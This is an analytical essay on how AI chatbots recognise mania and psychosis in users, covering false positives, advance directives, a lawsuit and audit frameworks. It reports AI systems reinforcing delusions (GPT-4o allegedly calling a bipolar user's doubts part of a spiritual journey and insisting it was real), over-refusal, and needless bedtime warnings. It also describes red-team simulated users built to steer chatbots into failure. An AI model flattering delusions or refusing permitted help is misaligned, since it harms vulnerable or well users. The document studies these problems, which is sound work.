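Models differ a great deal in how soon they recognise illness. In the thirty-day experiment by Sterna and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 began describing the user's state in clinical terms on day 3. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 did so by day 6, GPT-5.1 Instant on day 7 and GPT-5.1 Thinking on day 14. Six other models took between 21 and 26 days. Four never did, though their replies became more supportive as the user deteriorated.

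By day 3 the user had said that work was stressful, that adverts seemed to match his conversations at home, and that he had slept badly because he kept thinking about being watched through his devices. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right about this user, because the script was about someone becoming psychotic. But plenty of well people could say all of that in one week, which is a good reason to think the model acted too soon. To find out whether it is oversensitive, researchers would need a second script in which the user says the same things for three days, then gets a good night's sleep and loses interest. Neither Sterna and colleagues nor Nicholls and colleagues included such a user, so their experiments can show that a model misses illness or notices it late, but they can't measure a false positive rate.

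Some evidence points to errors in the other direction. In its announcement *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI admits that its previous model, GPT-5.2 Instant, could seem overbearing and make "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". In OpenAI's example, a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco, and the older model begins by assuring them that they are not broken. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor* reports that some Reddit users felt "infantilized" when ChatGPT treated a plain request for information as a sign of panic, and some cancelled their subscriptions. People who post complaints are not a fair sample, and OpenAI does not say how often the problem occurred.

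GPT-5.2 Instant was also one of the safest models with Lee, the delusional user in the test by Nicholls and colleagues. The same caution may have helped with Lee and annoyed the person who wanted dating advice, though the two behaviours could have separate causes. Either way, a developer who tested the model only on users like Lee would have seen nothing wrong with it.

### Can models judge capacity?

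*Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on summaries of 234 real cases that Turkish courts had referred to a hospital, and compared their answers with the recommendations of a board of three specialists. The models recommended full guardianship in 88–94% of the cases where the board did, and did not recommend it in 82–90% of the others. In 92–95% of the cases where a model recommended full guardianship, the board had recommended it too.

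Those last figures are so high partly because the board recommended full guardianship for two thirds of the people it saw. If the best results, 94% and 90%, held for a million chatbot users of whom 0.07% are ill, the models would flag 658 ill people and 99,930 well ones, so fewer than 1% of the flags would be right. This is only an illustration, because the conditions are different, but it shows how little we can infer about chatbot users in general from a good result in a courtroom or a clinic.

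The models did worst with people who needed partial protection. In 27 cases the board chose a form of guardianship that people request for themselves because of age, disability or illness. The models got only about 30% of these right and usually recommended full guardianship. This was partly because the summaries left out whether the person had asked for help. But ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet also misjudged most of the cases where the board chose only a legal adviser. An assistant with this tendency would serve Owen badly, since he may be able to decide tonight to stay up but not to resign.

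These cases were also very unlike a chat with Owen. Nearly half of the people had dementia, and only about 1% had bipolar disorder. The summaries included the specialists' findings, such as impaired insight and judgment in the sample case. So the models were combining observations that doctors had already made, whereas Owen's assistant would have to make its own.

Aydogan and colleagues also set thresholds in advance. A probability of at least 70% meant strongly considering full guardianship, and one between 25% and 69% meant closer review by experts. By the formula above, a 70% threshold makes sense if wrongful guardianship harms a person a little more than twice as much as rightful guardianship helps. Any threshold implies a ratio like this, and it is better to state the ratio so that people can dispute it.

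A second model may repeat an assistant's mistake instead of catching it if the models have not learned to follow expert judgment. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* tested three models on 44 cases about patient autonomy, six of them about capacity to consent. The models agreed with one another almost as well as the physicians on a panel did, with a kappa of 0.73 against 0.77, but their agreement with the physicians' consensus ranged from 0 to 0.32. It rose to between 0.73 and 0.82 after the researchers worked to bring the models closer to the panel, so models can evidently learn to follow a particular group of experts.

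Even an accurate description of a user may not lead to a sensible decision. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 clinicians with seven models on cases of neurodevelopmental disorder. In both groups, ratings of how well a patient functioned had no significant association with decisions about who should get support. Seven models is a small sample, so a real link could have gone unnoticed. The models also reported more intellectual humility than the clinicians, but this was unrelated to how consistently they decided. So an assistant telling Owen that it may be wrong about him is not evidence that it has judged him carefully.

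### People who only sound ill

Some well users write what an ill user might write. *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry* gives the hypothetical example of a message saying that "the cartel is after me". For most people who would send this, the right advice is to call the police or go somewhere safe. For a patient with under-treated paranoid schizophrenia, the same advice could strengthen a delusion. The assistant can't check whether the cartel is really after the user, and it can't observe the tone of voice or manner that would help a psychiatrist. Telling someone in real danger that they have a symptom could get them killed, so *C* is enormous and the threshold is very high. The assistant can still ask what happened, and say what to do if the danger is immediate, without agreeing that there is a cartel.

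The best evidence on mistaking a normal state for illness concerns grief. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked 41 models for advice on 19 cases, including someone grieving normally three weeks after losing a spouse. When the question was open or about therapy, the models recommended therapy for complicated grief, a lasting and disabling form, in 27% of replies. That figure overstates how often they mistook normal grief for illness. Of the 246 replies that mentioned the therapy, 211 either made it conditional on the grief persisting or said that the person didn't need it now. The other 35, about one reply in twenty overall, did neither.

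Religious claims are harder to judge because a delusion is by definition a belief that the person's community does not share. *Who's in Charge?* describes a group of conversations in which Claude validated "grandiose spiritual identity claims", such as being a prophet, a shaman or God. Many of these users also escalated their claims and repeatedly asked for confirmation, which is a good reason for concern. But shaman is a recognised role in some communities, so a user's claim to be one is weak evidence of illness on its own.

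A novelist who wants the next page of a paranoid narrator's diary may send exactly the words that a paranoid person would. The assistant can usually ask whether the request is for fiction, and most novelists will happily say so. The answer won't settle every case, since someone can present a sincere belief as fiction.

Claims of discovery are weaker evidence of delusion than they used to be. A few years ago, almost anyone who said they had solved a famous problem with a chatbot was mistaken, but in 2026 AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics. Most amateurs who announce such a result will still be wrong, which doesn't mean they are ill, but an assistant should no longer treat the claim itself as absurd. An assistant whose training ended before 2026 could even mistake accurate news for a delusion. An assistant would do better to help the user check the result, by running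 a theorem through a proof checker or testing Owen's formula against later earthquakes, and see how the user responds to the answer.

### Claude's reminder and its bedtime advice

Anthropic has twice faced complaints that Claude treated healthy people as though something were wrong with them. The first complaints were about a reminder that Anthropic can add to long conversations, which told Claude to stop opening its replies with praise, to examine claims critically, and to avoid reinforcing the beliefs of anyone who might unknowingly be experiencing mania or psychosis. Fitzgerald quotes these instructions in *The Long Conversation Problem* and says that users could read them in the visible record of Claude's reasoning, so people halfway through their work saw an instruction to check them for mental illness.

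The reminder's wording is known, but there is little evidence that it harmed users. Fitzgerald argues that it made people feel watched and doubt their own perceptions, and quotes one user who said that every long conversation turned into a discussion of the reminders. Fitzgerald does not count how many users were upset or compare users who saw the reminder with users who didn't.

The complaint about timing is still fair. According to Fitzgerald, the reminder appears in long conversations on any topic, and length alone is a weak sign of illness because people also have long conversations about software and novels. Most of the reminder's instructions would be good practice with any user from the first message. Following them becomes insulting when an assistant that has been warm for hours suddenly turns critical. Fitzgerald wants such safety measures to work invisibly. That would spare users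 the insult, but they would not know that an assistant was judging their state of mind, so they could not correct it if it was wrong.

The other complaints are about sleep. *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that hundreds of people on Reddit had described Claude telling them to rest, sometimes several times in one night. Some found it thoughtful, while others found it annoying, partly because Claude often had the time wrong. One user said it tended to happen at 8:30 in the morning. An Anthropic employee called the behaviour a "character tic" and said the company hoped to fix it in future models. This confirms that the behaviour is real, but we have only users' reports of how common it is.

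Nobody has established the cause. Experts who spoke to Quiroz-Gutierrez suggested phrases from the training data, hidden instructions, or a tendency to end conversations when the context window is nearly full. None of these requires any judgment about the user. If Claude tells people to go to bed at breakfast time, Owen has good reason to ignore the same advice at four in the morning, so the assistant would have to give him reasons specific to his situation, such as his six hours of sleep in three nights.

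### Whose writing looks like a symptom?

An assistant may misjudge some users more often than others. Flathers and colleagues cite earlier research in which a writer's tone, syntax and apparent demographic group changed the treatment that models recommended. Their own results are consistent with this. They presented each case as a clinician's notes, as a relative's plain prose and as a patient's hasty typing, with misspellings and missing apostrophes. When asked an open-ended question, the models mentioned the only drug approved in the United States for binge-eating disorder in 92% of replies to clinicians and 18% of replies to patients. The role and the writing style changed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the difference.

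Owen's long, unpunctuated messages could be a sign of racing thoughts, but they could equally come from a phone keyboard, a second language or the way he has always written. Human assessors may have similar trouble with people from other cultures, as the Maudsley researchers acknowledged, but they can ask a colleague or an interpreter.

A low overall error rate can hide this kind of bias. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of well users in a group that makes up one-twentieth of all well users, and 0.1% of the rest. Among a million well users, it would wrongly flag 2,500 people in that group and 950 outside it. The detector would clear more than 99.6% of well users overall, but 72% of the people it wrongly flagged would belong to that group.

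### What a false positive costs

A well user whom an assistant treats as ill may lose only a minute and some dignity. The harm is greater if the judgment lasts. An assistant with a memory could store its suspicion and use it to interpret every later burst of enthusiasm, and the user might never learn why the replies had changed. Someone whom doctors or relatives have wrongly disbelieved before may find this treatment much more painful than Owen would. A user who leaves in annoyance may also choose an assistant that agrees with everything, and will be worse off for it if they do become ill later.

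The assistant would probably make these mistakes more often with people who have already had a diagnosis. If Owen had mentioned an earlier manic episode, the assistant would be right to start from a higher *p*. But he would then get less benefit of the doubt than someone with the same history who hadn't mentioned it. If he noticed, he could stop telling the assistant how little he had slept, and it would lose some of its best evidence.

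## Can users decide in advance how they want to be treated?

A user who mentions an earlier manic episode gives the assistant a reason to doubt him later. He might mind this less if he could also tell the assistant how to respond when it doubts him. Some people with severe mental illness already leave similar instructions for their doctors, and researchers have tested whether the instructions help.

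### Directives and crisis plans

In a psychiatric advance directive, a person who is well states how they want to be treated if they become ill and lose the capacity to decide. They might ask for a drug that worked last time, refuse another, or name someone to decide for them. A joint crisis plan is similar, but the patient negotiates it with the treating team, usually with a facilitator's help, so the clinicians have already discussed what they would be expected to do.

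A self-binding directive goes further by instructing clinicians to overrule the person's later refusal of treatment. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after the hero who told his sailors to tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens and to ignore his pleas for release.

These documents often have less legal force than their writers may expect. *Why have I not been told about this?* (Hindley, Stephenson and colleagues, 2019) explains that the Mental Capacity Act lets people in England and Wales refuse treatments in advance or appoint someone to decide for them. But when it was written, doctors could use a separate law, the Mental Health Act, to overrule an advance refusal of psychiatric treatment. The only statutory exception for inpatients was non-urgent electroconvulsive therapy.

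Bipolar disorder suits advance planning unusually well because people can rewrite their directives after each episode. Hindley and colleagues cite an estimate that people with bipolar I disorder have an episode about every two and a half years. Someone who plans for dementia, by contrast, has never had it and will probably not recover to say whether the plan was right.

### Do the documents help?

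*Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) reports a French trial of 394 adults with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder. All had gone into hospital involuntarily within the past year, and psychiatrists had checked that they had decision-making capacity. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to receive a directive form and an offer of help from a peer worker, someone with personal experience of mental illness whose job is to support others. The form covered treatment preferences, early signs of relapse and ways of coping. The control group heard about directives and could write one, but received no offer of help from a peer worker.

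| Over twelve months | Form and peer worker (196 people) | Control group (198 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed a directive | 107 (54.6%) | 14 (7.1%) |
| Used it in a crisis | 29 (14.8%) | 5 (2.5%) |
| Had a compulsory admission | 53 (27.0%) | 79 (39.9%) |
| Had any psychiatric admission | 70 (35.7%) | 79 (39.9%) |

The offer therefore prevented a compulsory admission for about one person in eight, though the 95% interval for the difference is wide (4 to 22 percentage points). It did not significantly reduce admissions overall. Everyone in the control group who was admitted had at least one compulsory admission, whereas 17 of the 70 people admitted in the other group had only voluntary ones. Tinland and colleagues suggest that directives make people more willing to accept a voluntary admission in a crisis.

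It is less clear that the directives themselves caused the reduction. The group with peer workers had 26 fewer people with a compulsory admission, but its members' directives were followed in only 22 cases. Even if each of those cases prevented a compulsory admission, they would not account for the whole difference. Patients may also have benefited from discussing their last crisis with someone who had lived through one. Clinicians also knew which group each patient was in, which could have affected whom they admitted by force.

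Tinland and colleagues cite a 2019 meta-analysis of five earlier trials, which found that advance statements cut the risk of compulsory admission by 25%. The two best-known trials of joint crisis plans, both English, had different results. In *Effect of joint crisis plans on use of compulsory treatment in psychiatry* (2004), Henderson and colleagues followed 160 people, and 13% of those with a plan had compulsory admission or treatment, compared with 27% of those without. In *Clinical outcomes of Joint Crisis Plans to reduce compulsory treatment for people with psychosis* (2013), Thornicroft and colleagues tried the plans on 569 people, and the figures were 18% and 20%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some clinical teams in the larger trial had not properly taken up the plans, which may have limited their effect.

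### Do people want others to overrule them?

Hindley and colleagues surveyed people on the mailing list of a British charity for bipolar disorder. Of the 932 with the diagnosis who completed the survey, 88% wanted to plan their care in advance and 64% had not done so. About 77% thought it a good idea for a plan to hold even if the person no longer agreed with it during an episode, and 10% did not.

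Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed the reasons that 565 of these people gave. Among the 463 supporters, 89% said that illness distorts their thinking. One wrote, "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon." Of the 65 opponents, 40% said that their thinking when unwell was still valid, and about half had practical worries about writing or carrying out a directive. Among the supporters, 36% reported having been detained at least once, compared with 25% of the opponents, so many of the supporters knew from experience what detention was like.

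The survey can't establish what share of all people with bipolar disorder would agree. Only 5.6% of the mailing list responded, and people who reject their diagnosis seldom join a bipolar charity. The question also opened with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement. But the survey shows that hundreds of people want this option, for reasons drawn from their own episodes.

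An unexpectedly large number of respondents wanted to use a plan to refuse all medication. These people tended to be younger and to trust mental health services less. People can therefore use advance plans to refuse help as well as to accept it. For example, while he is well, Owen could tell an assistant never to comment on his sleep.

### Why should the earlier self win?

The usual justification is what philosophers call precedent autonomy, the principle that preferences a person stated while they had capacity take priority over those they state later without it. The principle appeals partly because many people look back on a manic episode and feel that it did not express who they are. If Owen has valued a steady job for ten years and has wanted to quit for one week, an instruction he wrote in the ninth year seems the better guide to his values. Following it also answers a standard objection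 to paternalism, since he consented in advance.

One objection is that people change their minds for good reasons. Suppose Owen wrote at 30 that nobody should help him resign while he was excited, but by 34 the warehouse has a new manager who makes him miserable. He did not know this would happen when he wrote the directive. He may also have written it just after an episode, when he was ashamed and his family was pressing him to promise something.

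The appeal to authentic values can also be disputed. Some people value what they do when they are high, and feel less genuine when they are cautious and medicated. An outsider who has to decide which Owen is the real one will be tempted to choose the one who keeps his job.

A more modest defence avoids this choice. Someone who hands a friend his car keys before a party does so because he expects to judge badly for a few hours, not because he thinks his sober values are truer than his drunken ones. On this account, a directive should bind only while the person's judgment is impaired, and Owen could be released from it by explaining sensibly what has changed at work. The drawback is that somebody must decide whether the explanation is sensible.

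### Who decides that the directive has come into force?

A directive helps most early in a manic episode, before the person has spent their money or lost their job. At that stage they may still have capacity, and people with capacity are normally free to change their minds. But if the directive takes effect only once they have clearly lost capacity, it may be too late to prevent much harm. Gergel and colleagues describe this as the main concern about self-binding.

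Gergel and the psychiatrist Gareth Owen have proposed that people write their own capacity test with a clinician they know and their family or friends. A general test assesses whether someone can weigh information. A personal one could add that this person starts giving away possessions about a week before he loses that ability. Hindley and colleagues mention a rival proposal, which relies on a personal account of risk to oneself instead of capacity.

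Disagreeing with the directive should not count as a sign that it applies. A clause such as "if I object, that is the illness talking" would make the directive impossible to cancel. Critics find the same circular reasoning in the concept of "lack of insight". Hours of sleep or amounts of money spent are better signs because someone else can measure them.

The United Nations committee on disability rights favours advance planning as a form of supported decision-making. But it objects to making respect for someone's choices depend on an assessment of capacity, whatever signs the assessment uses. Gergel and colleagues reply that many people with bipolar disorder want respect for their choices to depend on such an assessment.

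### Instructions for an assistant

Suppose that Owen had a manic episode in 2021 and, while well, gave his assistant these instructions:

- Warning signs: I sleep under four hours for two nights running and don't feel tired.
- Wording: Don't tell me I'm ill. Ask me, "Is this like 2021?"
- Cooling-off period: For 48 hours after you ask, don't help me resign, borrow money or write to strangers.
- Contact: If it goes on for a third night, remind me that I promised to ring my sister.

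The problem of timing is less serious here than in a hospital. A self-binding directive for doctors may authorise detention and drugs, so a mistake about capacity is grave, whereas Owen's directive authorises only a question, a reminder and a two-day delay. The assistant would not have to show that Owen lacks capacity, because soft paternalism allows a temporary pause when there is serious doubt about it, and he has agreed to the pause.

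His history also makes a warning much more likely to be right. Suppose someone with bipolar disorder has an episode every two and a half years, half of his episodes are manic, and each manic episode lasts eight weeks. He is then manic in about 3% of weeks, compared with the 0.07% of ChatGPT users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With the detector imagined earlier, which is 90 times as likely to flag an ill user as a healthy one, about 74% of warnings about him would be correct, compared with 6% for users in general. The real figure for him would probably be lower, since people with bipolar disorder often discuss its symptoms while well.

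The obvious weakness is that Owen can cancel the whole directive at four in the morning. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a user's later instruction normally replaces an earlier one, so once Owen wrote "forget what I wrote in March", the directive could only remind him of what he had wanted. A developer could instead let users choose, when they write the instructions, that any cancellation takes effect after two days. This would delay Owen by two days if he were well, and if he were manic he would have to wait, write the letter himself or open a different assistant. Because he could still get around the directive, both its usefulness and the harm it could do are limited.

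Few people would write such instructions without encouragement. In the French trial, 7% of the control group completed a directive, and they were in roughly the position of a user who has heard of a settings page. An assistant could offer to help draft the instructions, but Tinland and colleagues preferred peer workers to clinicians partly because peer workers seemed less likely to exert undue influence. A company that profits from Owen's attention has an interest in what he writes, so he would do better to draft the instructions with his sister or a doctor.

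### What ChatGPT's trusted contact feature offers

OpenAI's trusted contact feature, which it began to release in May 2026, gives users a limited form of advance choice. The user nominates someone, who must accept within a week for the feature to work. It alerts that person only about self-harm, and only after trained staff have reviewed the case, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour. Before any alert goes out, ChatGPT suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with the contact. The contact sees none of the user's chat with ChatGPT, but the privacy is only partial because OpenAI's reviewers assess the situation.

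Users can remove the contact whenever they like, so the feature is not self-binding. This protects a user who has fallen out with the contact, but it also lets someone who has come to believe that his sister is spying on him remove her just when she could help most.

The feature is also hard to find. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer who had never used ChatGPT saw no mention of trusted contacts while setting up an account. When she asked the voice version about the feature, it suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work with voice, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it in text chats to users in serious distress. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

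Offering it at that point misses much of the benefit of choosing in advance. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside told NPR that people in her organisation's peer support groups for suicidal thoughts wanted to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, which could make them reluctant to name anyone.

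Extending the alerts to mania would take more than changing the trigger. Contacts may be less sure what to ask after hearing that a relative seems unusually energetic than after hearing that self-harm came up. A false alarm could also start a family argument about whether the relative is ill again. Users could reduce this risk by writing the message themselves and choosing whether it goes out after one warning sign or several.

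### Did it matter that Michael Lines told ChatGPT?

A user suing OpenAI alleges that he disclosed both his diagnosis and his doubts. His complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), is dated 1 July 2026 and addressed to a court in San Francisco. No court is known to have ruled on the allegations. Dunya News' *California man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT worsened his mental illness* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that its models encourage users to seek real-world help.

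According to the complaint, Lines learned in 2024 that he had bipolar disorder, and by that autumn he had told ChatGPT about the diagnosis and his medication. ChatGPT's memory feature, which was on by default, saved both. In February 2025 he had a manic episode on a flight, and the crew diverted the plane. On 1 March he wrote that he believed he was the son of man but could not bring himself to really believe it. Later in the conversation he said he was "worried that I'm just in a crazy delusion". The model, GPT-4o, allegedly called his experience a powerful spiritual awakening and told him that doubt was "part of the journey". On 22 March he accused it of "GPT manipulation", and it allegedly tried to convince him that it was real. He attempted suicide at the end of that month and survived.

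If the quoted messages are accurate and fairly chosen, Lines had given the model his history and shown partial insight, and the model worked his doubt into the delusion. A better reply on 1 March would have taken seriously his worry that he might be delusional, asked about his sleep and medication, and suggested that he call whoever prescribed it. This would not have overridden him, because he had raised the possibility himself. InternetUA's *ChatGPT переконував чоловіка, що він Ісус* (2026), which follows reporting by Ars Technica, adds that ChatGPT did recommend professional help in some of the chats, so the failure may have been inconsistency.

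The complaint is weaker evidence about what caused his illness. The episode on the plane came almost three weeks before the messages of 1 March, so he may already have been manic. The complaint's figures also need checking, because it gives 0.07% of 800 million users as about 800,000 people, when the correct number is 560,000.

Lines had told ChatGPT facts about himself, but the complaint does not describe him asking it to do anything in particular if he became manic. An instruction such as "If I say I might be deluded, help me call my doctor" would have been much clearer than a diagnosis in a memory file. But a model that interprets a plain statement of doubt as a sign of prophecy could misinterpret a stored instruction in the same way. It would be safer for a developer to use separate software that looks for the warning signs and shows the user his instruction exactly as he wrote it.

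*OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user's brush with death* (So, 2026) describes what is reportedly the first complaint to focus on OpenAI's effect on disabled people. The user's lawyers argue that ChatGPT should have raised an alarm when he spent weeks making grandiose claims after disclosing that he had bipolar disorder. Some disabled users would welcome this closer attention, while others would resent a company watching them because of a diagnosis. Advance instructions would let each user decide what should happen when they disclose a diagnosis.

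The lawyers also want a court to make ChatGPT end conversations automatically when self-harm or suicide methods come up. By the complaint's dates, Lines first talked of dying about three weeks after he said he feared a delusion. An instruction tied to his early signs could have taken effect on the first day. OpenAI could also have changed the model's behaviour for everyone, whether or not they had disclosed anything. According to the complaint, when Lines asked ChatGPT to speak as God in October 2025, it replied that it couldn't impersonate a divine being.

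### People with no earlier episode

Advance choices can do little for someone who has never been ill. *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis* (Steakin, 2025) describes another suit against OpenAI, by Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old with no previous diagnosis of mental illness. He alleges that ChatGPT led to manic episodes and delusions that put him in hospital for more than 60 days. Before that, he had no warning signs to record and no reason to think he would need them. In the hospital records that Psychiatric News reported on, AI-related psychosis was most common among people in a first episode. Owen may also be in a first episode, since he has never mentioned a diagnosis.

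A developer could ask every new user a general question, such as whether the assistant should say something if their messages become worrying. This would reach some people before their first manic episode. But their answers would deserve less weight than those of someone who has been manic before, because most of them would be guessing about a state they have never experienced, and many would click past the question.

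Some people with a long history can't use these tools either. A person whose delusions never fully lift may have no well period in which to write a directive, and one who recovers without accepting that he was ill has no reason to write one. Psychiatrists in the French trial referred only people who had capacity, so its results don't cover people who never regain it. Others have nobody they trust enough to name.

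## How could an assistant's judgments about users be audited?

Most users will never write instructions in advance. They depend on the assistant to judge their state well, and somebody outside the conversation has to check whether it does. An audit would have to measure four things:

- Missed cases: how often the assistant carries on as usual with an ill user who needed something different.
- False positives: how often it treats a well user as ill.
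- Proportion: whether the response fitted the risk. An assistant could be right that Owen is manic and still be wrong to end the conversation.
- Equal treatment: whether people in the same state get the same response, however they spell and whoever they are.

Most published tests measure only the first. For example, *One-shot emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 written psychiatric cases to measure how often chatbots under-triage emergencies, or treat them as less urgent than they are. Avoiding under-triage matters, but a chatbot could do so by sending every user to hospital.

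### An audit with simulated users

The most thorough audit of this sort is *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, which came out in Nature Medicine on 7 August 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*. The researchers call their method SIM-VAIL. It works like this:

1. Psychiatrists on the team describe a vulnerable user. There are five, with depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment (a strong fear of being abandoned).
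2. They give the user something to want from the chatbot: agreement, permission for a risky step, reassurance, closeness, help in playing down symptoms, or admiration for an extreme state. Five vulnerabilities and six intentions make 30 personas. One is a manic user who is excited about, say, a sudden career change and presents it as urgent and obviously right.
3. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, plays the persona for up to ten exchanges with the chatbot under test. Its instructions are to steer towards a failure without admitting it, and it can stop once it gets one.
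4. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, reads the whole conversation and scores it from 1 to 10 on 39 scales. Thirteen of these concern mental health, such as reinforcing false beliefs or helping with risky actions.

The researchers ran every persona three times against each of nine chatbots, which made 810 conversations. Replies were most concerning with psychotic and manic users, and they also deteriorated fastest with them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average for overall concern, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. Grok 4 had the worst. (All nine models are now more than a year old.)

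Anthropic's models had played both the user and the judge, so the researchers audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 again with GPT-5 in both roles. Claude's score rose to 1.9, still lower than any other chatbot's, but the other scores came from the original audit and aren't quite comparable. The researchers also found that models judged themselves leniently, scoring their own replies 0.9 points lower, on average, than other judges did. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored the individual replies, was one of the nine chatbots, but the judge of whole conversations was not.

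The team also tried repairing conversations by replacing the first seriously concerning reply with a calmer one and letting the conversation continue. Over the next five exchanges, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale. This effect is small, but it came from changing a single message.

### Did the clinicians confirm the scores?

In the first version of the study, one psychiatrist on the research team checked the model judge. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer found the conclusions unpersuasive without human validation, and the editors asked for several experts. The researchers then recruited 27 doctors, who gave 488 ratings to 375 single exchanges without knowing which chatbot had replied or how the judge had scored the exchange.

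The judge's scores correlated with the doctors' at 0.49, while two doctors rating the same exchange correlated at only 0.41. So the judge was about as reliable as one more doctor, but that is a weak standard. Most of the doctors did not state a specialty, and those who did were mainly general practitioners. The doctors also saw only one message and one reply at a time. A correlation shows only that two raters put replies in a similar order, and they could still disagree about which replies are acceptable and which are harmful.

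Another reviewer's point matters more for Owen. Good therapy for psychosis often involves normalising unusual experiences, and patients who anxiously watch themselves for signs of relapse can become more likely to relapse. An audit that penalised every reassuring reply could therefore train chatbots to alarm people. The researchers replied that reassurance counts as concerning only when, for instance, it endorses a harmful belief or discourages someone from seeking help.

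SIM-VAIL also tests models through the interface that programmers use, without the system prompts and memory of the consumer apps. Its conversations last ten exchanges, far fewer than Owen has had. SIM-VAIL is good evidence about how a bare model behaves early in a conversation with someone who is ill.

### Real conversations and model juries

*DelusionEval* replays real conversations rather than invented ones. GPT-5.1 checks each new reply for 16 behaviours, from endorsing a delusion to expressing romantic feelings. Moore and colleagues cite the kappa of 0.57 from the earlier chat-log study as evidence that this scoring is reliable, but a Gemini model, not GPT-5.1, did the scoring in that study.

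The bigger limitation is that all 18 people whose conversations Moore and colleagues used had come to harm, so the test doesn't measure how often a model misjudges users who are well. They did count refusals, which made up 5.4% of replies overall and 18.4% in the conversations chosen for metaphysical themes, but nobody assessed whether those refusals were right. Many people who are well enjoy talking about metaphysics, and an auditor would want to know whether models refuse them as often.

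Combining several model judges may not be more reliable than using the best one alone. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* tested this with 16 messages adapted from published descriptions of patients with psychosis. Four models replied to each message, and Reese and colleagues asked seven yes-or-no questions about every reply, which made 448 verdicts. Two human raters without clinical training agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.80. The best model judge agreed with their joint verdicts at 0.75, and a majority vote of three models at 0.74. The vote probably did no better because the two weaker models could outvote the best one.

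The models judged some things much better than others. The best one matched the humans perfectly on whether a reply suggested professional help, but the jury's agreement with the humans was only 0.34 on whether a reply embellished the delusion. Judging whether a refusal was proportionate is surely more like the second task. A developer could trust a model to count how often an assistant mentions doctors long before trusting it to decide whether Owen should have got his letter.

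Flathers and colleagues come closest to testing equal treatment, because they wrote each case in three versions, in the words of a clinician, a relative and a patient. The models advised consulting a professional in 66% of replies to clinicians and 95% of replies to the other two. That difference is reasonable, since clinicians are professionals themselves. Most models gave this advice about as often to patients as to relatives, despite the patients' misspellings. But when the question was open-ended, the models mentioned the approved drug for binge-eating disorder to 36% of relatives, twice the share of patients. An assistant can evidently treat people alike in one respect and not in another, so an audit has to check each kind of response separately.

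### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

OpenAI has published three measures of how much its October 2025 update improved replies to users with signs of psychosis or mania, and they differ a good deal. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, an automated grader found that 92% of the new model's replies met the company's standards, compared with 27% for the previous GPT-5, an 89% cut in failures. OpenAI estimated a 65% cut in real use. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesired replies, which is the smallest improvement of the three and the one that depends on human judgment. The comparisons involve different models and conversations, so the figures needn't match.

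OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so 8% is not the failure rate for ordinary users. OpenAI did not report how often the new model treated a well user as ill.

In a December 2025 post, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 each refused 0.075% of harmless requests on suicide and self-harm, and Haiku 4.5 refused none. These requests were single messages on topics such as research into suicide prevention. A model can answer all of them and still refuse to help an excited man who wants to resign. Opus 4.5 also did worse in longer conversations, responding appropriately in 86% of test conversations with several turns, compared with 98.6% of single messages with a clear risk.

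Anthropic also gave its models older conversations in which Claude might have been flattering the user, and measured how often they changed course appropriately. Opus 4.5 did so 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic said it had trained Haiku to push back more, which users could find excessive, and had reduced this tendency in Opus. Haiku 4.5 was also the model that Sterna and colleagues thought told their simulated user to leave too soon. Publishing only one of these results would make Haiku look either much better or much worse than its rivals.

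Anthropic's summaries for newer models describe over-refusal without giving rates. Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including on user wellbeing, and said Claude Opus 5's was among the lowest of recent models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 similarly describes a model that rarely refuses harmless requests on sensitive topics. Its mental health evaluations cover suicide, self-harm and disordered eating, but not psychosis or mania.

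| Source | Missed cases | False positives | Proportion | Equal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIM-VAIL | Yes | A few healthy users, but mostly scored for other faults | Partly | No |
| Moore and colleagues | Yes | No | Counts refusals without judging them | No |
| Reese and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Flathers and colleagues | Not the aim | Two cases of normal distress | Partly | Yes, by who is asking |
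| OpenAI | Yes | No published rate | By its own standards | No published result |
| Anthropic | Yes, mainly self-harm | Harmless requests about self-harm | Partly, in longer conversations | No published result for mental health |

### What if the experts disagree?

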